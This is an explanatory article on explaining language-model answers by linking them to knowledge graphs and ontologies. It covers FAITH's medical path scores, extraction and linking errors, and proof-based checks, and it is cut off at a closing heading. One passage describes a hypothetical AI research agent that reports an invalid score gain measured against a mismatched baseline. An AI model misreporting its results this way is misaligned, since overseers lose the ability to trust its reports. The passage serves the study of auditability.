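# Explaining language-model answers by tracing them to ontologies and knowledge graphs

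## Ontologies, knowledge graphs and the idea of tracing an answer

Tracing to an ontology is a way to explain a language model's answer. A system splits the answer into statements and links each one to an explicit store of facts and rules. A reader can then find the statement in the store or follow the steps that derive it from the stored facts and rules. The method combines language models, which write text by predicting it piece by piece, with knowledge representation, an older branch of computer science that puts facts and general rules into a form a program can reason over.

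An ontology is a formal account of the kinds of things in a domain, their relations and the rules that hold among them. A knowledge graph is a store of particular facts, usually organised by an ontology. In practice, usage is looser. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) calls the definition of a knowledge graph contentious, and traces the phrase to 1972 and its present popularity to Google's announcement of its own Knowledge Graph in 2012. In the paper's example, a graph can hold "Santiago is the capital of Chile" as a single link, while "all capitals are cities" needs an ontology or a rule. Wikidata, built by volunteers, and DBpedia, extracted from Wikipedia, are large public graphs. Many companies, including banks, keep private ones.

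### A film graph

The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, one fact in the form subject, relation, object. Six triples describe an invented film:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| The Lantern Ferry | type | Documentary |
| The Lantern Ferry | directed by | Ines Varga |
| The Lantern Ferry | produced in | Hungary |
| The Lantern Ferry | release year | 1994 |
| Ines Varga | born in | Hungary |
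| Hungary | type | Country |

Documentary and Country are classes (kinds of thing), and the relation "type" places an item in a class. Real graphs also give items identifiers, because different items can share a name. Wikidata's identifier for Santiago de Chile is Q2887, which distinguishes the city from Santiago de Cuba and from an indie rock band of the same name.

An ontology adds axioms, which are general rules. Four will do for the film:

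- Subclass: every documentary is a film.
- Domain: anything that has a "directed by" link is a film.
- Range: anything that a "directed by" link points to is a person.
- Disjointness: no person is a country.

A reasoner, a program that applies axioms to facts, derives that Ines Varga belongs to the class Person from the "directed by" triple and the range axiom, although no triple in the table states it. It can derive that The Lantern Ferry is a film either from its being a documentary or from its having a director, and someone who doubts the conclusion can inspect either derivation.

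Domain and range axioms work as rules of inference and don't keep badly formed triples out. If the domain of "director" is Film and an editor adds a stage play with a director, the reasoner raises no error and derives that the play is a film.

### What follows, what conflicts and what is missing

Logicians define "follows from" through models. (The word has nothing to do with language models in this use.) A model of a graph is a possible state of affairs in which all its triples and axioms hold. Graph G entails graph H if every model of G is also a model of H:

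G ⊨ H if and only if Mod(G) ⊆ Mod(H)

So the film graph entails "Ines Varga is a person", because that statement is true in every situation where the table and the axioms are true.

A graph is consistent if it has at least one model. If a program mistakenly adds the triple "The Lantern Ferry, directed by, Hungary", the graph becomes inconsistent, because Hungary is a person by the range axiom and a country by the table, and the disjointness axiom forbids it from being both. Without the disjointness axiom, there would be no contradiction, and the reasoner would derive that Hungary is a person. Because an inconsistent graph has no models, the inclusion above holds trivially and the graph entails every statement. Tracing an answer to such a graph is therefore worthless until someone repairs it.

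If the program adds the false statement "directed by Pál Orosz", nothing conflicts, because films can have two directors. Even an axiom allowing only one director per film would not expose the error, because the standard ontology language does not assume that two names refer to two people. A reasoner would conclude that Varga and Orosz are the same person, unless the graph also stated that they are different. Consistency is therefore a weak test of truth, since it can rule out a country as the director but usually not a plausible wrong name.

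Missing facts raise a separate problem. The table has no triple listing Austria as a co-producer of The Lantern Ferry, so whether Austria co-produced it is "unknown" on an open-world reading and "no" on a closed-world reading. Hogan and colleagues consider the open reading the better default for large and incomplete graphs. *From Symbolic to Neural and Back* (2025), a survey of work combining graphs with language models, describes knowledge graphs as reliable but typically incomplete and costly to curate. A compromise is the local closed world, in which the owner declares part of the graph complete. A tourist board that holds every flight in its timetable can answer "no" about a missing flight and still leave the rest of the graph open. When a program checks a language model's statements, the reading determines whether a true but unrecorded fact counts as unverified or as an error, which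 measurably affects how often the check is right.

An owner who wants to enforce completeness uses a different tool, a validating schema. The schema might require each film to have a release year and its country of production to have an explicit "type Country" triple. A validator lists violations without inferring any new facts. SHACL, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, is a common language for writing such constraints.

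### OWL and SPARQL

The standard language for writing axioms is OWL, the Web Ontology Language, also from W3C. It covers the four kinds above and many more, including relations that run both ways, relations that chain together, and classes defined by a count (a polyglot is anyone fluent in at least two languages). It adopts the open-world reading. Because OWL is so expressive, no algorithm can correctly decide entailment for every ontology that uses its full range of features. Hogan and colleagues explain that engineers mostly either accept a reasoner that may miss some entailments or restrict the features so that the reasoner always stops with the right answer. They suggest restricting the features in domains such as medicine, where a missed entailment could do harm.

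SPARQL is the standard language for asking questions of a graph. A query is a pattern of triples with variables in some positions, and the database returns every way of filling the variables that matches stored triples. This one asks for films whose director was born in the country of production:

```
SELECT ?film WHERE {
  ?film :directedBy ?person .
  ?person :bornIn ?country .
  ?film :producedIn ?country
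}
```

The query returns The Lantern Ferry from the film graph, and three triples account for the match. W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), which defines this matching procedure, is still a working draft; the latest finished standard is version 1.1, from 2013. Plain matching uses only stored triples, so a query for all persons in the film graph would return nothing, even though the axioms entail that Varga is one. To find Varga, the owner must either run a reasoner first and store what it derives, or use a database that applies the axioms while it answers. W3C's *What’s New in SPARQL 1.2* lists a separate draft on entailment for the second approach.

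### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a question *x*, it computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats. What it can state without consulting a source depends on its trained weights, and Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave those weights the name parametric memory. Their system added a search step. A retriever found passages *z* in Wikipedia, software joined each passage to the question, and the model generated its answer *y* from the two together:

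p(y | x, z) = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Each token therefore depends on the question, the retrieved text, the tokens generated so far and the model's weights. To use a graph in the same way, software writes the relevant triples as lines of text and puts them in the prompt.

The formula does not separate what the passage contributed from what the weights contributed. Lewis and colleagues found that on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, their system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer. Models in 2020 were much smaller than today's, but the mechanism is the same. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a method that trains retrieved knowledge into an added parametric memory, so that later answers can use it without retrieval. The prompt then no longer contains the text that a fact could be traced to.

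### The proposal and the demand for it

The proposal is to link every statement in an answer to something a person can inspect: an item in the graph, an axiom, or a derivation that combines them. "Ines Varga directed The Lantern Ferry" links to one triple, while "Ines Varga is a person" links to a triple and an axiom.

Longer derivations work the same way. *Explaining Enterprise Knowledge Graphs with Large Language Models and Ontological Reasoning* (Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trader who buys 0.3 units of an asset at a price of 124 and later sells at 147. One rule accepts the order because the market is open, another values the position at 37.2, and a third computes the return, 0.3 × 147 − 37.2 = 6.9. The reasoning engine, Vadalog, records which facts and rules produced each new fact, and a language model turns the record into prose. An auditor who disputes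 the 6.9 can check the price or the rule used to compute it.

Linking each statement to its evidence may not be enough, because statements depend on one another. Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, imagine an AI research agent that reports a score of 58.1 against a baseline of 52.3, a gain of 5.8. Both scores match the logs, but the baseline comes from a different version of the test data, so the comparison is invalid. They propose a graph that links claims to evidence and to the other claims they depend on. They note that such a graph does not guarantee truth, because extraction can drop context and the links can be wrong.

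In medicine, part of the demand comes from law. A 2016 US law excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes which functions qualify. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, one condition is that the software should enable a professional to "independently review the basis for recommendations" and not to rely primarily on them. A vendor whose product shows the basis for its recommendations may therefore avoid medical-device regulation.

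Lawyers have reason to trace a model's answers because courts can sanction them for citing authorities that don't exist. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three attorneys had breached professional conduct rules after a brief cited authorities that AI had invented, and issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. Checking citations against a complete register of cases would expose invented ones. A real case that the brief misdescribes is harder to catch, because the register would also have to record what the case decided.

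In *Auditable by Construction*, Lunyakin (2026) argues that a financial explanation is unusable if nobody can trace it to authoritative sources. The paper cites US supervisory guidance from 2011, under which banks should subject their models to "effective challenge" by independent reviewers. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that text in April. It keeps effective challenge, but a footnote excludes generative AI. It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, which would seem to cover a plain graph lookup. The guidance therefore no longer supports the argument for these tools, but banks still need controls for them under their own governance, so the commercial motive for traceability remains.

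### Before, during and after the answer

A graph can enter at three points, and the point of entry limits what a trace can establish. (The survey by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, uses "before" and "during" for stages of a model's training, which is a different scheme.)

The graph can supply context before the model answers. Software retrieves the triples about The Lantern Ferry and places them in the prompt, and the model then writes its answer. The trace records what the model was given. Lunyakin tested a system of this type on 145 questions about company filings. It was no more accurate than BM25, a standard keyword search. Both answered 10 to 12% of the questions correctly, compared with 4.1% without retrieval. The system's citations were somewhat more traceable, scoring 0.515, or 0.052 above keyword search. None of its 426 evidence items came from the wrong company, compared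 with 16.8% and 20.2% of the items from two keyword-based methods. These gains are useful to an auditor, though most of the answers the auditor could trace were wrong. Word matching also had the largest weight in the final ranking of evidence, so the graph mainly determined which passages were eligible and identified their sources.

A system can use the graph while producing an answer. For example, a model translates "Who directed The Lantern Ferry?" into a SPARQL query, and the database returns Ines Varga. To find where the director was born, a program can start at the film, follow "directed by" to Varga, and then follow "born in" to Hungary. The query or path records how the result was obtained, provided that the system reports the result unchanged. It does not show that the query matched the question. If a user asks for the director's nationality and the system looks up a birthplace instead,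 the trace accurately records the retrieval of the wrong fact.

A graph can be used to check an answer after the model has written it. Wang and colleagues describe systems that turn a finished text into triples and look for contradictions, and others that compare the text's claims with a trusted graph and prompt the model to revise. Such a check can find errors in a draft, but it cannot explain why the model wrote the draft, because the graph was used only afterwards. When the model revises, its prompt includes the findings of the check, so the graph is used before the new draft is written and can influence it.

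The film graph contains the triple for "Ines Varga directed The Lantern Ferry", so it supports that statement wherever the statement came from. An explanation that cites the triple is faithful only if the triple led the model to the name. If the name came from parametric memory and the system attached the triple afterwards, the explanation is unfaithful. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation and include causal influence in their formal definition of a faithful citation. The printed answer and its citation can be identical in both cases, so checking the triple confirms that the statement has support but doesn't show how the model reached it.

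## Mapping a model's sentences to statements in a graph

A system that checks a language model's sentences against a knowledge graph must first translate them into triples, the form in which the graph stores statements. This is easy for "Ines Varga directed The Lantern Ferry" because the sentence makes one claim, both names match items in the film graph, and the verb matches the relation "directed by". Real answers are harder to translate because they run to several paragraphs, use pronouns and synonyms, and contain claims that match no single triple.

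FAITH, a fact-checker for medical answers, is a well-documented example of the full process. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces it to test how well a medical graph can judge answers without a reference answer written by a doctor. FAITH runs after the model has answered, so it tests support rather than faithfulness.

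### How FAITH processes an answer

In FAITH, GPT-4o first lists the medical entities in the answer and writes the relationships among them as triples, such as "dry cough, symptom of, bronchiectasis". The prompt includes five examples from clinicians. FAITH prompts GPT-4o in several rounds to pick up claims it missed, and instructs it to re-examine its list with suspicion to catch claims it made up.

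The software then matches each name in a triple to an item in the graph, a step called entity linking. An answer may contain "haemoptysis" where the graph has "Hemoptysis". FAITH looks up both terms in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US National Library of Medicine resource that groups synonyms from about 200 medical vocabularies under shared identifiers. If either entity in a claim has no match, FAITH labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score.

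FAITH also uses UMLS as the graph, which has 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relationships. It searches the graph for the shortest path between the claim's two entities, because searching every path would take far too long. It then scores the claim against that path, and averages the scored claims to get a score for the whole answer.

### The path score

Write the path *p* as entities e₁ to eₖ joined by relations r₁ to rₖ₋₁, and let r̂ be the relation in the claim *t*. FAITH first computes a relation similarity:

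S(p, t) = (1 / (k − 1)) × Σ cos(rᵢ, r̂), summed over i = 1 to k − 1

An embedding model turns each relation's name into a list of numbers. The cosine then measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, from 1 (the same) to −1 (opposite). S is the average over the relations on the path. The full score is

W(p, t) = S(p, t) × [ Σ e^(α·PR(eᵢ)) / u(rᵢ₋₁, r̂) + 1 / u(rₖ₋₁, r̂) ]⁻¹, summed over i = 2 to k − 1

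PR(eᵢ) is the PageRank of an entity in the middle of the path, which measures how central that entity is in the graph. The term u is the co-occurrence of two relations, which is higher when they are closely tied in the graph, and α is a constant set to 100. The brackets contain one term per step, so every extra step lowers the score. A very central middle entity lowers it further, because a connection through a generic entity is treated as weak evidence.

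Both examples here use a similarity of 0.8 and a co-occurrence of 0.5. A one-step path has no middle entity, so the sum is empty and the score is 0.8 × (1/0.5)⁻¹ = 0.40. For a two-step path whose middle entity has a PageRank of 0.001, the brackets contain e^0.1/0.5 + 1/0.5 ≈ 4.21, so the score is 0.8/4.21 ≈ 0.19.

| Path | PageRank of middle entity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One step | none | 0.40 |
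| Two steps | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| Two steps, more central middle entity | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Scores run from −1 to 1. Zhou and colleagues read a positive score as agreement with medical knowledge and a negative one as contradiction.

### How well the scores matched clinicians

In the main tests, five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3-8B, Llama 3.1-8B and the medical model OpenBioLLM) answered four sets of medical questions, three of them multiple-choice. FAITH's scores distinguished all five models (p < 0.004), while ROUGE-L, which counts shared wording, and BERTScore, which compares embeddings, rated them about the same on average. Current models are far more capable than these five, and their errors may be rarer and harder to detect.

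In a robustness test, GPT-4o rewrote each answer ten times. FAITH's scores barely changed, with an average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.014, compared with 0.910 for BLEU-4, which measures similarity in wording. But GPT-4o was instructed to keep the medical terms and relationships unchanged. The test therefore shows that sentence structure has little effect on FAITH's scores, but not how they would change if an answer used a different name for the same disease.

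Twenty UK clinicians each graded five answers, drawn from a pool of 16 questions. FAITH's scores correlated with their judgments at 0.696, compared with 0.081 for BLEU-4. FAITH's correlation accounts for a little under half of the variation in the ratings, which is good for an automatic measure, though the sample was small.

Zhou and colleagues also asked clinicians to mark the most incorrect claim in each answer they had rated below full marks for factuality. FAITH identified those claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. In 83.6% of cases, the marked claim was among the five that FAITH scored lowest. The significance of that figure depends on how many claims each answer contains, because a random ranking of ten claims would put the marked one in the bottom five half the time.

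FAITH's scores correlated at 0.61 with experts' ratings of 345 summaries of clinical trials. FAITH also tended to score true claims higher than false ones in two fact-checking collections, of 750 and 300 claims. When GPT-4o declined to answer the questions on which its FAITH scores were lowest, its accuracy on the rest rose more than with a filter based on the model's own uncertainty.

Replacing UMLS with either of two other medical graphs changed performance but not the ranking of the models. Deleting 20% of the entities or adding 20% false links made results worse, but the paper reports no such loss from deleting 20% of the links. In the extraction step, repeated rounds of prompting mainly improved recall, and the suspicious rereading helped precision. Cheaper extraction models did slightly worse than GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the approach can't verify knowledge missing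 from the graph and that extraction errors carry through to the score.

### Extraction errors

FAITH's inventors object to using language models to judge factuality because the models can hallucinate, but FAITH relies on a language model to extract every claim it checks. This choice is defensible because extracting a text's claims is easier than judging whether they are true. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the paper's researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated its source, and another 13 were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text.

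An extractor with medical knowledge can also correct an answer's mistakes when it should record them. If an answer states that insulin raises blood sugar and the extractor writes "insulin, lowers, blood sugar", the graph will support a claim that the answer never made. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by prompting the model to copy each claim exactly, however implausible, and to correct nothing. The system extracts at most ten claims from an answer, so much of a long answer may go unchecked.

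Extracted claims can also be too large or too small. If the extractor treats "Varga directed and edited the film" as one claim, a triple about directing may seem to support all of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the checker repeatedly accepted multi-part claims on evidence for one part. Splitting too finely can remove qualifications, turning "the drug is safe in adults without kidney disease" into "the drug is safe". *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the small pieces to find evidence, then scores that evidence against the whole original claim. This seems a sensible compromise, but it is difficult with a graph of plain triples because the qualification may have no matching triple.

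Writing the claims as triples adds further errors. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026) sorts them into wrong relations, wrong entities, extra triples and missing triples. If a relation or entity is wrong, the reader gets a verdict on a different claim from the one the model made. An extra triple attributes a claim to the model that it didn't write. Missing triples are the most difficult for an auditor because the trace has no record of the omitted claims.

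Even a low error rate per triple can leave errors in most documents. *Beyond Chunks and Graphs* (2025) reports a manual check of 50 documents in which extraction had 95.9% precision and 98.2% recall, but only 16 documents had no errors. Similarly, if a system maps each claim correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every claim in a ten-claim answer right only about 60% of the time.

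The choice of extractor can greatly affect the error rate. *FIRME* (Zhang, Gao and Shiao, 2026) describes a graph that the investment firm Vanguard builds from calls with investors, and also reports tests on companies' earnings calls. Between 3.3% and 7.4% of the extracted relationships failed a check against the source text. The error rate for mapping a mention to a standard name varied far more. On earnings calls, it was 2.8% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.16% with GPT-5.4-mini. These checks did not cover whether the extractor got the relation or its direction right.

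### Round-trip tests

One way to measure what is lost in translation is to start with triples, have a model write them up as prose, extract triples from the prose, and compare the two sets. Zhang and colleagues did this with 1,000 sampled graphs from each of their two collections. Precision was between 0.95 and 0.98, so nearly all the extracted triples were correct. Recall was about 0.9 for investor calls but only 0.70 to 0.79 for earnings calls, where more than a fifth of the original content was lost. Some of that loss may have occurred when the model wrote the prose, and the test can't separate it from loss in extraction. On the other hand, prose written from triples should be easier to convert back into triples than ordinary prose.

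In *Semantic-KG*, Wei, Morrell and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard. They accepted a text only if GPT-4o recovered exactly the triples it came from, after minor tidying of the names. The success rate fell for graphs of more than 12 triples, but a human checker judged 99 out of 100 accepted texts to be correct. This strict round-trip check is therefore a good filter for short passages, although it rejects many.

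*Data Overdose?* (2025) runs the test in the other direction, from a sentence to a triple and back to a sentence. It adds a fourth field for context to each triple and uses embedding similarity to compare the rebuilt sentence with the original. Embeddings handle opposite relations poorly, which also affects FAITH's path score.

### Linking errors

A correct triple is no use if its names point to the wrong items. Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, audited two widely used programs that link text to UMLS. They took 40 answer options from medical exam questions and judged every link by hand:

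| Linker | Links | Correct | Too generic to be useful | Wrong | Options with at least one correct link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMap | 180 | 64 (35.6%) | 45 | 71 | 40 of 40 |
| scispaCy | 122 | 57 (46.7%) | 23 | 42 | 36 of 40 |

MetaMap found at least one correct link for every option by returning a great many links, most of them useless or wrong. This is not tolerable in an explanation, because each wrong link sends the reader to evidence about something else, though it may be when software retrieves background material. These rates may not apply to FAITH, because it looks up names that GPT-4o has already isolated, which should be easier than finding them in running text.

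The edition of the graph also affects the mapping. When Zeng and colleagues kept scispaCy's method for finding names fixed and moved from the 2020 edition of UMLS to the first 2021 edition, the average number of linked concepts per exam question rose from 57.7 to 71.8. Of the 25 studies they reviewed, 84% did not report the edition, which a reader needs to repeat the trace reliably.

A language model can also supply the identifiers itself. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave 68 hospital discharge summaries to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded. They asked the models for codes from SNOMED CT, a large clinical terminology. Without a search step, 11% to 19% of the codes the models produced did not exist in the current US edition. The models had the most trouble with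 short abbreviations for blood tests. In most settings, about 4% to 5% of the codes were once valid but now inactive.

Software can catch most of the invented codes with a simple check. SNOMED CT codes end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and most of the malformed codes had the wrong one. Retrieval, in which the software gave the model five candidate concepts for each mention, nearly eliminated invented codes. However, Claude Opus 4.6's precision fell from 68% to 20%, although a separate overlap score rose from 9% to 15%. The model was now choosing real codes, but most of them didn't match the reference labels. This is arguably worse for tracing than inventing codes, because a lookup reveals when a code doesn't exist but not when a real code is for the wrong condition.

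The accuracy figures should be discounted somewhat because Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing linker that produced many of the reference labels. They acknowledge this bias. It does not affect the counts of nonexistent codes, which depend only on the official list.

### Claims that do not link

Zhou and colleagues call the exclusion of unverifiable claims a conservative choice. It is conservative about each claim, since FAITH scores none without evidence, but it can inflate the answer's overall score. Suppose an answer makes five claims, and the three that link to the graph score 0.40, 0.40 and 0.19. FAITH reports their average, 0.33. If the two unlinked claims counted as zero, the average would be 0.20. An invented drug name typically won't link, so an answer can score higher because some of its claims are too wrong to check.

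The closed-world reading, which counts every unlinked claim as an error, would also be unfair because it would penalise true statements about new drugs or rare conditions. Some sentences also make no checkable claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that examples and hypothetical cases can unfairly lower a model's score if a checker treats them as factual claims, and it scores verifiability separately. The simplest remedy is to publish both the score and the share of claims it covers, since a score of 0.33 on 60% of an answer's claims means something different from the same score on all of them.

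Some systems insert an unrelated concept when linking fails, which hides the failure. Zeng and colleagues found this in the code of several medical question-answering systems that build a graph around the concepts in each question. The code inserted "Serine", an amino acid, when no concept in the question linked, and "Ethanol" when none in a candidate answer did. None of the papers describing these systems mentioned this. In one of the systems, QA-GNN, 58.8% of answer options in the test set had no linked concept. Displaying such a graph as an explanation would show the reader information about alcohol for an unrelated question.

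### What a path supports

Even with perfect extraction and linking, a claim can be false when the graph has a path between its two entities, because the path shows only that they are related. For example, both names in "Ines Varga died in Hungary" link to the film graph, which has a one-step path between them, "born in". If the embedding model gives "born in" and "died in" a similarity of 0.8, and their co-occurrence is 0.5, the claim scores 0.40, although the graph contains nothing about her death.

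Paths are also easy to find in a dense graph. Zeng and colleagues started from the concepts in biomedical research questions and followed UMLS relations outwards. Within five steps, they reached an average of more than a million concepts, over a quarter of the total. This density may explain why FAITH tolerated the loss of 20% of its links, since another path usually connects the same concepts. Path length is also a poor guide to quality. In tests with one family of language models, deeper paths from question to answer helped more than shallow ones.

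FAITH relies on relation similarity to tell a true claim from a false one about the same two entities. Zhou and colleagues introduced it to separate relations such as "indication" (a reason to give a drug) and "contraindication" (a reason not to). But everything inside the brackets of the formula is positive, so a claim gets a negative score only if the average cosine is negative. Embedding models learn from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites tend to appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings can be similar. If the two terms had a similarity of 0.8, a recommendation to give a patient a harmful drug would score as well as a correct one. Even at 0.3, it would score 0.15, which FAITH's scale counts as agreement.

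Wei and colleagues tested how well various methods detect such reversals. In their biomedical data they swapped relations such as "increases effect" and "decreases effect", wrote both versions as text, and used each method to judge whether the two texts had the same meaning. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.655. Labeling every pair "same" would score about 0.67, because half of the pairs matched. The same embedding model scored 0.986 when the swap replaced an entity, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model given both texts, scored 0.974 on the swapped relations. The test used whole passages rather than relation names, so it doesn't measure FAITH's error rate, but it suggests that embeddings are poorly suited to this step.

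Averaging the similarities can also raise the score of a false claim. Suppose a drug treats an infection and the infection causes fever. The path from the drug to fever contains the relation "causes", which raises the score of the claim that the drug causes fever. A logical derivation avoids this because each step has to follow from a rule.

FAITH's score separated true from false claims on average. It is better suited to ranking answers, or to choosing which claims a person should read first, than to certifying any one claim. Systems that check claims against documents can give more graded verdicts. In *AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares each triple with passages from scientific papers and labels it as supported, partly supported or overclaimed. Because a language model makes the judgment, the reader has to trust it or reread the passages.

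### Starting from the graph

A benchmark can avoid most of the mapping by starting from the graph. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) picks an item from Wikidata, chooses three of its triples, and asks a model for a short overview that must include those three facts. Software turns each triple into a sentence. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, and a language model then decide whether the answer states that fact. Because the item and triples are chosen in advance, the benchmark doesn't need to link names or extract claims.

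The fact-level check agreed with human judgment 87.74% of the time. An earlier filter, which tests whether the answer is about the right item, agreed 79.19% of the time. Reversing the direction therefore removes some sources of error but leaves a difficult reading task. It also works only for questions built from the graph. The model's answer is about 200 words long, and the fact-level check covers only three facts in it, so any other claim can be false without affecting the result.

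## Checking and explaining answers by logical proof

FAITH's path scores measure how closely a graph connects two terms, not whether a claim about those terms follows from the graph. A reasoner can prove that some claims follow. Once a claim is written in formal terms, the reasoner derives it from the ontology, refutes it by deriving a contradiction, or does neither.

### Derived, refuted or merely consistent

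Take an invented drug ontology with five statements:

1. No antibiotic is an antiviral.
2. Every antibiotic is an antimicrobial.
3. Amoxicillin is an antibiotic.
4. Oseltamivir is an antiviral.
5. Oseltamivir treats influenza.

| Claim | Result | Statements used |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin is an antimicrobial | Derived | 2 and 3 |
| Amoxicillin is an antiviral | Refuted | 1 and 3 |
| Amoxicillin treats influenza | Neither | None |
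| Amoxicillin treats strep throat | Neither | None |

The reasoner checks the claim c against the ontology O. It derives c if O ⊨ c, and refutes c if O and c together have no model. Otherwise c is merely consistent with O, meaning it is true in some of the situations that O allows and false in others.

The claims about influenza and strep throat get the same result, although only the strep throat claim is true. Amoxicillin has no effect on the influenza virus, but nothing in O rules out amoxicillin as a treatment.

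The ontology's owner could add the axiom "only antivirals treat influenza". The reasoner would then derive from the influenza claim that amoxicillin is an antiviral, and so refute the claim. But if an answer said "paracetamol treats influenza", meaning that it relieves the fever, the reasoner would also derive that paracetamol is an antiviral. It would find no contradiction, because O has no statement about paracetamol. How many errors such a check catches therefore depends on which exclusions the owner wrote down, and how carefully.

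The example treats amoxicillin as a single item, but many medical ontologies treat a drug as a class. The claim "All amoxicillin is antiviral" then doesn't make the ontology inconsistent, because the axioms can all hold if the class is empty. A consistency test alone would miss the error, so the software must also check for classes that can't have members.

Some ontologies can be used to prove claims but not to refute them. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (Yang, Chen and Sattler, 2026) uses EL, a restricted logic that is common in biomedicine. The paper's version of EL can express that one class falls within another, but not that two classes are disjoint. Axioms of this kind never contradict one another, so a reasoner can't use them to show that a claim is false.

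### Justifications and repair

The refutation of "amoxicillin is an antiviral" needs only the claim and statements 1 and 3. This set is a justification for the contradiction. For a derived conclusion α, Yang and her or his colleagues' definition is the standard one: a set of axioms J, taken from O, is a justification if

J ⊨ α, and no proper subset of J entails α

For a contradiction, the set includes the claim and has the same property: without any one of its members, the conflict disappears.

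The deletion filter is a simple way to find such a set. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its methods for conflicting constraints. The program starts with all five statements and the claim, and removes one at a time. If the rest still conflict, it leaves that one out; if the conflict disappears, it puts it back. The conflict remains after 5, 4 and 2 are removed, but removing 3, 1 or the claim ends it, so the program keeps those three. This example takes six checks, but SNOMED CT has over 350,000 axioms, so software for large ontologies needs faster methods.

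A justification for a contradiction shows that the statements in it can't all be true, but not which one is false. If an editor had misfiled oseltamivir as an antibiotic, the reasoner would reject the true claim that it is an antiviral. A verdict of "false" alone would mislead the reader, but the justification would help because it would include the misfiled fact.

One conclusion can also have several justifications, as "The Lantern Ferry is a film" does in the film graph. If an editor decides that The Lantern Ferry isn't a film and deletes the "type Documentary" triple, the reasoner still derives the conclusion from the "directed by" triple. To remove a conclusion, the editor has to break every justification for it, and in large ontologies there may be a great many.

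Deleting a statement to resolve a conflict can discard true information along with the error. A gentler repair is to weaken the statement until the conflict disappears. For example, "amoxicillin is an antiviral" could become "amoxicillin is an antimicrobial", which is less specific and, in this case, true.

### A loop of checks and corrections

Monti, Kutz and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies*, propose using these tools to correct a language model while it answers. Their loop has five steps:

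1. The model answers a prompt that asks for a short reply in simple terms that the ontology covers.
2. A translator turns the reply into logic.
3. A reasoner tests the result together with the ontology.
4. If they conflict, software extracts a minimal inconsistent set, which is a justification for the contradiction.
5. A verbaliser puts that set into ordinary language, and the software sends it back to the model as an objection, possibly with a suggested repair.

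The loop uses only the model's prompts and replies, so it can work with a model whose weights are private. The preference for short replies comes from an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token has a probability *p* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 0.001, a 500-token answer would be correct about 61% of the time. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, so it underestimates the accuracy of models that correct their own errors.

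Suppose a model answers, "Amoxicillin is an antiviral that treats influenza." The reasoner finds that the first half contradicts the ontology, and the software replies, "But no antibiotic is an antiviral, and amoxicillin is an antibiotic!" The model revises its answer to "Amoxicillin is an antibiotic that treats influenza." This is consistent with the ontology, so the loop stops. The user still receives the false claim that amoxicillin treats influenza, which is the error that matters most to a patient.

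Translation errors can do extra harm when the checker's objections are fed back to the model. If the translator drops the "not" from "amoxicillin is not an antiviral", the resulting objection might cause the model to drop a correct answer.

The paper is a roadmap and has no experiments. *Beyond Statistical Parroting* (Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues) describes a 2025 follow-up in which Vsevolodovna and Monti use OWL ontologies and reasoners to give a model repeated feedback. *Building Trustworthy AI* (Al Machot, Horsch and Ullah, 2024) proposes a similar pipeline, also without experiments. In that pipeline, the model writes its answer directly as triples in a fixed vocabulary, which would make translation easier.

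*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) tested a related loop, in which a theorem prover checks a language model's explanations and the model refines those that fail. On one collection of questions, the method needed an average of 3.0 rounds, compared with 4.31 for an earlier system. The researchers also measured how faithfully sentences were translated into logic by turning the logic back into sentences. The average scores on three collections were 0.79, 0.78 and 0.60, better than the earlier system's but low enough to suggest that the prover was often checking something slightly different from the original sentence.

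### Can the model follow the logic?

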